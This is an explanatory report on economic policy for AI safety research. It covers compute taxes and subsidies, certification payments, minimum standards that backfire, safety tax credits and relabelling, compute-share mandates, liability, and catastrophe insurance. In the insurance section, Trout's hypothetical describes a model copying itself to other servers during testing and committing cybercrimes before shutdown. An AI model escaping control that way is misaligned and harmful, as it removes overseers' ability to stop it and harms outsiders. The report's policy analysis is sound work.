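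When harm is frequent, a regulator can also see whether a rule is working. Around 40,000 people a year die on US roads, so a rule that prevented a tenth of those deaths would soon show up in the statistics. Suppose instead that five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new rule halves that chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 61% to 78%, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

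Rules and taxes may also have less time to work in AI. Companies respond to energy prices quickly by the standards of most industries, but Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that in one major study, only a little over half of the long-run effect on patents came within five years. In the scenario behind Gan's model of the AI race, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months. A tax or standard introduced at the start of that period would come too late to change much of the research. This is a reason to act early, as is the growing lead of the dirty technology in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

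The small number of leading AI developers makes rules harder to study and easier to enforce. Aghion and colleagues could compare thousands of patent holders, but a rule that applied to every leading AI company would leave no similar companies for comparison. A handful of companies can also influence the rules more easily than thousands can. But inspectors could visit every one of them. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made it easier for governments to check compliance and to tighten the limits as substitutes improved.

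## How would taxes, subsidies and minimum standards work on AI developers?

Taxes, subsidies and minimum standards can all make AI safer, but in economic models a badly designed one can make it less safe. A small subsidy can speed up a race between developers, and a weak standard can lead one company to leave the safety work to another. Rewards and penalties that depend on a certified level of safety do better in these models than general help with safety costs, but they need a test that developers cannot easily game. Governments have tried few of these policies on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from models with assumed parameters and from studies of tax breaks for other kinds of research.

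### Subsidising the $10 million project

The $10 million safety project would save society $100 million on average but the developer's owners only $5 million. A $5 million subsidy would let the owners break even, and the public would gain far more than it paid.

If the project also delays a release by a week, and a week is worth $20 million to the developer, the subsidy has to be $25 million. That is still a good deal for the public, but in a closer race a week might be worth $100 million. The developer would then need $105 million, which is more than the project's benefit, even though the project costs no more and works just as well.

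Much of the cost of delay is not a loss to society, because customers who leave one developer usually go to another. The government would still have to cover that cost to persuade the developer to do the project. If every developer had to do the same project at the same time, none would fall behind, and the week's delay might cost each one only $2 million. The subsidy could then fall to $7 million, which is a reason to combine subsidies with a rule that applies to every developer.

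Subsidies can also go to companies that don't need them. A developer with as much to lose as Anthropic would save $81 million on average from the project, enough to cover both the project's cost and a $20 million delay.

### Changing the price of computing power

A government could tax or subsidise computing power instead of paying for particular projects. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how this would affect developers racing each other. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

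Two formulas describe what the compute achieves:

performance = *B* × (performance compute)ᵝ

safety = *A* × (safety compute)ᵅ / (performance)ᶿ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its research is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves.

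If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2 to the power of (*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If *θ* is 2, safety falls by about 29%, because the added danger outweighs the extra safety work. If *θ* is 0.5, safety rises by about 19%.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in the example. Above that threshold, a tax on compute would help and a subsidy for all developers would do harm. Below it, the effects reverse. *θ* could be low, or even negative, for products such as self-driving cars, which people may not buy unless they are safe. Nobody has measured *θ* for the most advanced AI systems, so governments can't use this model to decide whether to tax or subsidise compute.

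*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other arguments for and against AI taxes. A tax could pay for government oversight, and tax offices already have auditors and ways of collecting money. But companies might move to countries with lower taxes, or treat the tax as a fee and not change their behavior. A tax on compute would also misprice harms that depend on how people use a system. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. The revenue could make such a tax worthwhile even if the higher price did little to improve safety.

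*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a tax that labs would pay voluntarily. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to others. In this scheme, an independent body would help labs share data and compute, charge them for the added danger from the resulting speed-up, and spend the fees on alignment research. Labs would take part if the fee was less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. However, the fee rises with the size of the possible catastrophe, so a fee that covered the full harm might be more than any lab would pay. The scheme also fails if too much of the funded research improves capabilities, because each new deal would then add to the danger.

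### Helping one developer or all of them

Jensen and colleagues find that a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving a single developer a large enough compute subsidy. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one stops worrying about speed and spends its subsidised compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the others stay in the race and the favoured developer uses some of its extra compute to go faster.

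The result for very large subsidies assumes that developers care about winning but not about how soon they build advanced AI. If they also want it sooner for its own sake, the favoured developer might keep rushing after its rivals had given up. The model also leaves out the dangers of giving one company so much power.

When a subsidy is moderate, it is hard to know which developer should receive it. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which turns compute into performance twice as effectively as the other, and halve the price of compute for one of them. If higher performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve, subsidizing the more productive developer works best, because a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. If higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, no subsidy is best.

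In many of the cases studied, subsidising the more cautious developer is the wrong choice, because its rival cuts corners to keep up and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. Subsidising the developer that is less worried about disaster can work better because that developer then has less reason to rush. The cautious developer is the better choice if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

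Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them. The model also lets each developer make only one decision. In reality, a government that subsidized the less careful company would give the others a reason to become less careful before the next round.

### Paying for certified safety

Governments can avoid choosing a developer by offering the same terms to all of them. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same researchers, compares three approaches: cheaper inputs for safety research, subsidies for developers that certify a minimum level of safety, and penalties for those that fall short. All three improve safety more than subsidies for compute that developers can use as they like. The certification subsidies and penalties can be significantly more effective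 than cheaper inputs, both in cost and in the safety they achieve.

Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on safety, and the government offers to pay 25% of its safety spending. If the developer raises its spending to $110 million, the government pays $27.5 million for $10 million of extra work. Most of the subsidy goes to work that would have happened anyway, and the developer can spend the money it saves on capability research.

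Now suppose that reaching a certified level of safety would take $140 million of work, and the government offers $40 million to a developer that reaches it. The payment covers the extra $40 million of work, but the developer receives none of it if it stops at $110 million. The government pays $1 for each extra dollar of safety work instead of $2.75.

A fine of more than $40 million for missing the same target would have a similar effect, and if everyone complied, the government would pay only for the audits. Developers might welcome a fine large enough to stop their rivals from cheating, for the same reason that some of them call for industry-wide rules.

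Certification also works better than rewarding companies for a good reputation, because it depends on how safe a developer is after receiving the money. A company that became careless once it had the subsidy would fail the test. But in the follow-up work, auditors check developers' spending plans, and a plan to spend $140 million does not guarantee that the system will be safe. If auditors used benchmark scores instead, they would face the problems that Ren and colleagues found, such as scores that rise just because a model is more capable.

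### How a weak standard can backfire

A minimum standard can reduce safety when two companies share the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for a hospital. They first agree how to divide the revenue, which rises with the system's final level of safety. The provider then does some safety work, and the specialist adds more.

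The specialist usually builds on whatever the provider has done. If the provider does less, the final product is less safe and earns less, so the provider has a reason to do its part. A standard that applies only to the specialist weakens that reason, because the provider can do nothing and the law will still make the specialist do enough to reach the minimum.

The table applies their formulas to a case where the companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

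| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the standard of 0.49, the provider saves the whole cost of its safety work and loses only a little revenue. The specialist does nearly twice as much safety work as before and keeps almost no profit, but it is still better off than if it left the market.

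A lower standard can reduce safety more. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the standard, so a standard of 0.38 would cut it by 24%. If the standard is below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it carries on as before.

A standard cannot backfire in this way if it is at least as high as the safety level companies would reach without it, which is 0.5 here. Any product they sell must then be at least that safe, although a standard that is too strict could stop them from selling anything. The regulator has to know that level to set the standard, and it is hard to find out in an industry that changes every few months.

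Regulating both companies solves the problem more reliably. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company wanted the other to do more safety work, but neither could trust the other's promise to do it. The standard requires both to do it, which could be another reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof covers a simple version of the model in which the companies work only on safety. They also find the effect in simulations where companies improve both safety and performance.

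Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the provider does any safety work, so the provider keeps the same share even if it does less. In Tsoy's model, they agree on a fee after that work is done, and clients will pay less for a system that leaves them with more to fix.

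Tsoy's order is closer to how developers usually sell access to a finished model, while Laufer and colleagues' order better fits a partnership agreed before training begins. A rule that covers both the provider and the specialist works in either case, so a regulator doesn't need to decide which order is right.

### A tax credit for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want the US to use its tax system to make safety research more profitable. They propose a special tax credit for the research and tax breaks for customers who buy safe AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from developers whose systems turn out to be unsafe and use that money to fund public safety work.

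US politicians are reluctant to regulate AI because they think it would slow down American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. One argument for a tax credit is that it makes safety research cheaper without making capability research more expensive, so a government can offer one without waiting for China to do the same.

This argument works for safety projects that cost money but take little time. It is weaker for projects that delay a release, because a credit based on spending does not cover losses from the delay. In the earlier example, the credit would have to equal 250% of the project's cost to make up for losing a week worth $20 million. The plan's penalties would also fall mainly on companies that pay US tax, which would bring back some of the disadvantage the credit was supposed to avoid. Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier version of the article, notes the concern that companies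 might move abroad to escape the penalties.

Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. He writes in AI Frontiers that hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and in his view the drug credit changed what they spent it on. AI companies are also rich, so a credit might affect which team gets the next engineers. But a medical regulator can check whether a drug works before approving it, and no equivalent test exists for most safety research. Narotzki reports that the plan would therefore start with broad types of spending that auditors can verify and refine them later.

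Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for developers that spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group wanted Congress to include it in a 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

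It is unclear how much the 25% benefit would be worth to a developer. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives $10 million, described as income the developer would not pay tax on. That would save the developer $2.1 million at the US corporate tax rate of 21%, whereas a normal tax credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million. For the $10 million project, the tax exemption would be worth about $0.5 million and the credit $2.5 million, neither of which would cover the $5 million gap.

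The requirement to spend more than last year also creates odd incentives. In Haykel's example, the credit applies to all $40 million, so a developer that spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for spending $1 million more. Paying only for the increase would cost the government much less. But under either version, a company that doubled its safety budget would find it harder to qualify the next year, so it might gain more by raising the budget gradually.

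Many AI developers also lose money and owe little tax, so a credit is worth little to them unless the government pays it in cash or lets them sell it. Haykel suggests both options.

The existing US research credit already helps capability research. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* explains that the credit covers some of the cost of renting computers for research. It also argues that reserving capacity in another company's data centre should qualify. If the general credit becomes more generous to AI companies, a safety credit will have to be larger to give safety research the same advantage over capability research.

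### Would companies relabel their research?

Companies might claim a research credit for ordinary spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that taxes companies at a lower rate if they spend enough of their revenue on research. From 2008, companies that qualified paid 15% instead of the usual 25%. The threshold was 3% of revenue for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

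The programme gave companies close to the threshold a strong incentive to reach it. Suppose a large company has revenue of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million yuan, and spends 29 million yuan on research. Spending 1 million yuan more would raise its research spending to 3% of revenue and save it about 10 million yuan in tax. The company would save as much by relabelling 1 million yuan of office costs as research in its accounts.

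Chen and colleagues found in tax records that unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. The programme raised reported spending by 25% among large companies in 2011. But other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same threshold, which suggests that companies had relabelled some of these costs as research. Using a model fitted to the data, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. They also estimate that doubling real research would raise a company's productivity by 9%.

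If AI developers relabelled the same share, a 25% safety credit would cost the government about 33 cents for each dollar of real safety research. That figure includes research the developers would have done without the credit, so each dollar of additional research would cost more.

Relabelling could be more common in AI safety. An auditor can usually tell a scientist's salary from an electricity bill, but many AI projects could count as either safety or capability research. The eight areas that would qualify under Haykel's proposal include data privacy and ways for people to work with AI, which companies have commercial reasons to study anyway.

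Arbel replies in AI Frontiers that labs already spend as much as they want on capabilities, so they would have little reason to risk their reputation by diverting a modest safety subsidy. But a company can profit without diverting anything, by relabelling existing work as safety research and collecting the credit. The Chinese companies relabelled without an elaborate scheme, and an AI lab could too.

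The requirement to publish findings would help, because outside researchers could see what the government had paid for. Close inspection would also help. Chen and colleagues find that a credit for every dollar of research works better than a threshold when relabelling is rare, but that a threshold can work better when relabelling is common, because tax officials can concentrate on the few companies that qualify. That advantage matters less for AI, because there are few enough leading developers for officials to examine every claim under either system.

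### Rewarding sales instead of research

Governments can also reward developers when they sell a safe product. Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers who use certified AI systems, perhaps worth 10% of what they pay. An uncertified rival would have to cut its price by 10% to compete. Unlike a research credit, this reward grows with sales, so a developer might be willing to delay a release to get certified. The credit would also apply to foreign companies that sell in the US.

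A customer credit could be expensive, however. If customers spent $100 billion a year on certified systems, the credit would cost $10 billion, much of it for purchases they would have made anyway. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements for certification and update them once or twice a year. Early certificates might therefore be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, which customers already ignore.

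Public procurement costs less because the government is buying AI systems anyway. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", companies with a strong safety record would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading lab. But the government could also use that influence to demand things unrelated to safety.

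Arbel also recommends awards. He points to the Baldrige award, a US prize for well-run organisations that carries no money, and cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned that estimate. In another US programme, workplaces that receive public recognition for safety have injury rates about 50% below their industry average. This is weak evidence that recognition prevents injuries, because safer workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify. An award for AI safety would cost little to try, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give up a lead worth billions.

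### Moving computing power directly

Governments could require developers to use a certain share of their computing power for safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling very advanced AI, over four years. According to AI Frontiers, the team doing this research received only 1% to 2%, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. A legal minimum would be harder to abandon. Bengio and colleagues, cited by Gan, call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also cites an AI Futures Project proposal to set minimum shares of compute for both safety research and customers.

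Setting both minimums would also limit capability research. If a lab had to use at least 15% of its compute for safety and 45% for customers, it could use at most 40% for capabilities. A safety minimum alone would not do this. In Gan's race model, labs that had to do more safety research took compute away from customers and sped up.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government define when using AI to automate AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would give a company incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only if the company crossed that threshold. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to help more people benefit from existing AI.

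This plan would cost little if the danger never appeared, but it relies on the government noticing the danger in time, so Fist and colleagues want companies to share more information about how far they have automated their research. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments might regulate it badly. They want any policy to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without putting cautious labs at a disadvantage.

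Gan compares taking extra compute for safety from a lab's customers with taking it from the lab's capability research. Taking it from customers gives them a worse service now but does not delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but also means people live with each dangerous system for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models, and for any compute the lab would release once it finished its capability research.

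The best source depends on how much of that released compute customers could use. The table shows how much each source reduces the total hazard per unit of service customers lose.

| Customers' share of compute after capability research ends | Taking compute from customers | Taking compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

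Above 63.5%, finishing capability research is so valuable to customers that they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer for it. Below 63.5%, a delay harms them less, so capability research should give up some compute too.

In Gan's main example, customers can lose services worth about two months of normal use. That is enough to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to nearly 15% if the share stays constant. The lab does better by concentrating safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. As mentioned earlier, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

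These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. They use the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's race model, and they assume that half of all safety learning would happen without dedicated compute. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The model also assumes a single lab that follows the rule exactly, so it leaves out the racing response.

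The conclusion that labs should take safety compute from customers may not apply to real labs. Gan assumes that capability research uses 50% of compute, but finds that the conclusion changes if that share is above about 64%. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but Gan concludes that on those figures a lab should take safety compute from capability research, even if customers could use everything it later released.

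Any rule about shares of compute also needs inspectors who can tell how a lab uses its compute. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from running one, which would help inspectors check how much compute goes to customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. The customer share will also become harder to check as labs use more AI systems to do research, because running a model for a customer can look much the same from outside as running one to design its successor.

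## Can liability and insurance make safety research pay?

Liability and insurance can make safety research pay when the possible harm is small enough for a developer or its insurer to cover. In a larger disaster, a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, and insurers do not sell enough cover to make up the difference. One advantage of liability and insurance over subsidies and rules about computing power is that nobody has to decide in advance which work counts as safety research. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself what prevents them.

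### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In either case, the prospect of damages makes the company count harm to others as its own cost. The $10 million project lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%, so under strict liability it would cut expected damages from $1 billion to $900 million. A company that could pay in full would save $100 million, which is the project's whole benefit to society.

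The developer in the example is worth only $5 billion, which makes it judgment-proof, so the project saves it only $5 million. The project would break even only if the developer had $10 billion to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that companies in this position also take up too many dangerous activities. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of that loss would fall on others.

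Negligence can work better for a company that cannot pay full damages, because taking care removes the threat of liability instead of making it slightly less likely. Suppose a court would treat the $10 million project as part of reasonable care. A developer that skips the project has a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. If it does the project, it owes nothing even if the accident happens. The project now saves $50 million in expected losses, and any developer worth more than about $1 billion would do it.

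When safety costs money rather than effort, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite, that companies take more care under strict liability. Part of a company's spending on safety is also effectively free, because the company would have lost that money anyway if it went bankrupt. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) notes that this saving matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example it is worth about $90,000, too little to change the developer's decision.

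A bigger weakness of negligence is that it does little to reward research. Courts judge care partly by what other companies do and what people knew at the time, so a developer is not negligent for skipping a precaution nobody has invented. Inventing one may even hurt the developer, if courts then expect it to use the new method. Under strict liability, a developer gains from any discovery that prevents accidents because it avoids paying damages, though only up to the amount it could have paid.

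Many developers may already be open to negligence claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may treat voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, as evidence of reasonable practice. The argument is stronger when companies have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to such standards. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but could lead cautious lawyers to advise against making them.

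### Making a developer count more of the harm

One solution is to charge developers more for the accidents they can pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. In the running example, the large accident has a 1% chance of happening and would leave $95 billion unpaid, so the expected unpaid loss is $950 million. Suppose the same weaknesses also create a 20% chance of a near miss. Punitive damages of $4.75 billion for a near miss would charge the developer that amount in expectation, because 0.2 × $4.75 billion is $950 million. If the project cuts both risks by a tenth, it saves the developer $95 million in expected punitive damages as well as the original $5 million, for a total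 of $100 million, which equals the benefit to society.

This works only if near misses are fairly common and the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the award would have to be $19 billion, which the developer could not pay either. A project that prevented only the rare accident would save nothing in punitive damages. US law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, the award in the example would be 95 times the compensation.

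Compulsory insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that the developer pays now. Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on damages they would not otherwise have had to pay. Full cover would cost the $5 billion developer $1 billion at a fair price, while going without would cost it $50 million on average.

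Insurers are unlikely to sell one developer $100 billion of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the most that any one company can buy at about $20 billion. If the law required that much, a fair premium would be $200 million, and an insurer that recognised the project's value would cut the premium by $20 million. The developer would also save $5 million by protecting its own assets, so it would save $25 million in total and do the project. It would still refuse a project that cost $30 million and reduced the risk just as much, although that project would also be worth $100 million to society.

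Premiums encourage care only if the insurer can see what the developer does. In Shavell's model, a company with full insurance and a flat premium takes no care, because accidents cost it nothing. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but Shavell points out that it may not know how well a utility trains its nuclear operators. Safety research is more like the training, because an insurer can count the researchers without knowing whether they are working on the right problem.

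Where insurers cannot observe care, Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can work better than an insurance requirement, because it does not weaken the incentive to take care among companies that meet it. If every developer had to hold $10 billion, each would have enough at stake to at least break even on the project. But the requirement would force out some smaller companies whose work would do more good than harm. With fewer developers, the race could slow, as it does in some models, but the remaining developers would gain more power.

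An industry fund makes other developers pay when the one responsible cannot. Suppose five developers, each worth $5 billion, agree to cover one another's accidents. Victims could then collect up to $25 billion. The developer considering the project would still save only $5 million, but its four rivals would save $20 million between them, so they would have reason to share the project's cost or insist that the developer do it. Trout doubts that collective liability would be enough alone, because the companies would still have to organise.

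The table compares these arrangements for the same $10 million project.

| Arrangement | Expected saving for the developer | Would it do the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million | No |
| Negligence, if the project counts as reasonable care | $50 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages, with a 20% chance of a near miss | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion of insurance, premium reflects the project | $25 million | Yes |
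| $20 billion of insurance, flat premium | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium reflects the project | $100 million | Yes, but nobody sells it |
| Full insurance, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Shared fund of five developers | $5 million, plus $20 million for its rivals | Only if the rivals help or insist |

These savings don't account for delay. If the project also delayed a release by a week, and that week was worth $20 million, $20 billion of insurance would no longer be enough to make the project pay, unless the insurer required the same project of every developer.

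### Should governments wait for evidence of harm?

Liability responds to harm after it happens, whereas a ban tries to prevent it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares the two in a model where researchers can improve either of two technologies. Either might be harmful, but people find out only by using it. Gans ranks four policies by how well they serve society. Liability does at least as well as a tax on the harmful technology, and the tax does at least as well as a ban on using it. A ban on researching it comes last.

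Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology causes 15 in damage. After one round, using it does more harm than good (10 − 15 = −5). After two rounds, it is worth using despite the harm (20 − 15 = 5). Governments may therefore want some researchers to keep improving a technology they know is harmful. A ban on its use removes the reward for improving it. A ban on research is worse, because people can keep using the version that does more harm than good while nobody improves it.

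Liability beats the tax in this model because it makes users account for some of the harm a technology might cause before that harm is proven. Suppose technology A has had two rounds of research and is known to be harmful, while B has had one round and has a 25% chance of being harmful. Gans assumes that governments can tax only proven harms, so B is not taxed. Users then value A at 5 and B at 10, although B is worth only 6.25 after subtracting its expected harm of 3.75. Under liability, B's users know they may have to pay later. They cannot pay more than the 10 they gain, so they expect to pay 2.5 and value B at 7.5, which is still too high but closer to its true value.

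The ranking depends on the harm being moderate. In the main model, two rounds of research can outweigh the damage, and a technology has at most a 50% chance of being harmful. Gans says that a much larger harm strengthens the case for bans, because no realistic improvement would make the technology worth using. Gans also assumes that users and researchers can switch technologies freely once they learn about a harm. That assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for an AI system that people can no longer control. The case for testing before release is also stronger if laboratory research can reveal the harm, a possibility Gans considers in an extension.

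*Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about intervening after release. In its model, a firm can investigate possible harm before release, and a regulator can later investigate, fine the firm or ban the product. If the regulator acts efficiently after release, the firm stops investigating. To keep the firm investigating, the regulator has to make decisions that would otherwise be inefficient. The paper also finds cases where the regulator should do all the investigating, so less research by the firm is not always a loss. This problem doesn't arise in the main version of Gans's model, where nobody can discover harm before release.

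### When do insurers reduce risk?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that expects its insurer to pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if companies were taking too little care for reasons that insurers can correct, and insurers do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers can inspect companies, leave them with part of each loss, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them.

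Trout sees little need for insurers to police accidents that mainly hurt customers, because customers can go elsewhere. He expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

He had expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason for AI insurance, but concluded that it is not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion in damages, although many AI start-ups could not. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race between developers, the spillovers from safety research, the industry's shared reputation and overconfident founders matter more.

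If, as that guess implies, $20 billion in cash would not change how a company behaves, a $200 million premium probably would not either. The insurer's power would come mainly from refusing cover to a company that needs it to operate legally. This would in practice make the insurer a licensing body, and the quality of its inspections would matter more than its prices.

A single insurer covering all developers would also have a reason to fund some safety research. Suppose a new monitoring method costs $50 million to develop and would save 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, in expected claims from each of five developers. An insurer that covered all five would save $100 million, twice what the method cost, but one that covered only a single developer would lose money. Trout thinks an insurer covering all developers might support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing models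 for dangerous abilities, and possibly on understanding models' inner workings.

He does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they cover. Insurers collect premiums on today's systems, so they would gain nothing from a safer design that no client planned to use, even if that design later proved far more valuable than better monitoring. Governments and charities would still have to fund that work.

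Trout recommends a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and leaves routine accidents to the ordinary market. It would apply to a few major developers and encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it covers). It would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. A single insurer would avoid the risk that competing insurers might cut prices and relax their demands to win business. But a mutual owned by the leading developers could be too lenient with its members or obstruct newcomers, so it would need outside supervision.

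Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He also argues that governments have little reason to require insurance for the smaller accidents that such companies already cover, a conclusion that does not obviously help his employer.

### Bonds, implants and nuclear plants

The best evidence on the judgment-proof problem comes from Texas oil and gas producers. Some used to go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their wells and deal with the pollution. In the early 2000s, Texas made producers post bonds, which are guarantees from a third party, usually an insurer, to pay if the producer does not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies the effect of this requirement by using differences in when it reached each producer, which were unrelated to the producers' safety records.

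About 5% of producers, mostly small ones, left the market immediately. They were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply. For AI, this suggests that compulsory cover would mainly affect small developers, whereas the most capable systems come from large ones. Insurers also know a lot about leaking wells because there have been many.

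Companies can deliberately make the judgment-proof problem worse. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied how firms responded to growing liability for diseases that appear years after exposure to a hazard. They estimate that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests making parent companies liable as one way to prevent this.

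In *Punishing Robots* (2019), Galasso and Luo discuss how liability could affect innovation in AI. Their evidence on how legal risk affects invention comes from medical devices. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they studied what happened after a maker of defective jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the possible legal costs.

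Patents for implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own inventions showed no significant change. Liability therefore discouraged work by companies that had nothing to do with the defective product. Something similar could happen if victims of an AI accident sued cloud providers, data suppliers or open-source programmers. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes making the model's developer the only company liable for certain catastrophes, which would avoid this problem.

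Galasso and Luo found a more encouraging response to accidents with CT scanners in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021). In late 2009, the press reported that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation. Patents for ways of reducing the danger then rose for radiation scanners relative to other devices, as did new products. This shows that fear of a known harm can direct inventors towards preventing it, but it was not a clean test of liability, because the bad publicity also changed what hospitals wanted to buy. The same economists found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that US states which limited doctors' and hospitals' liability had fewer patents for medical devices, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer ones.

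Legal risk can therefore encourage or discourage research, depending on how large it is and who bears it. Trout cites a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that liability encouraged innovation among manufacturers up to a point and discouraged it beyond that.

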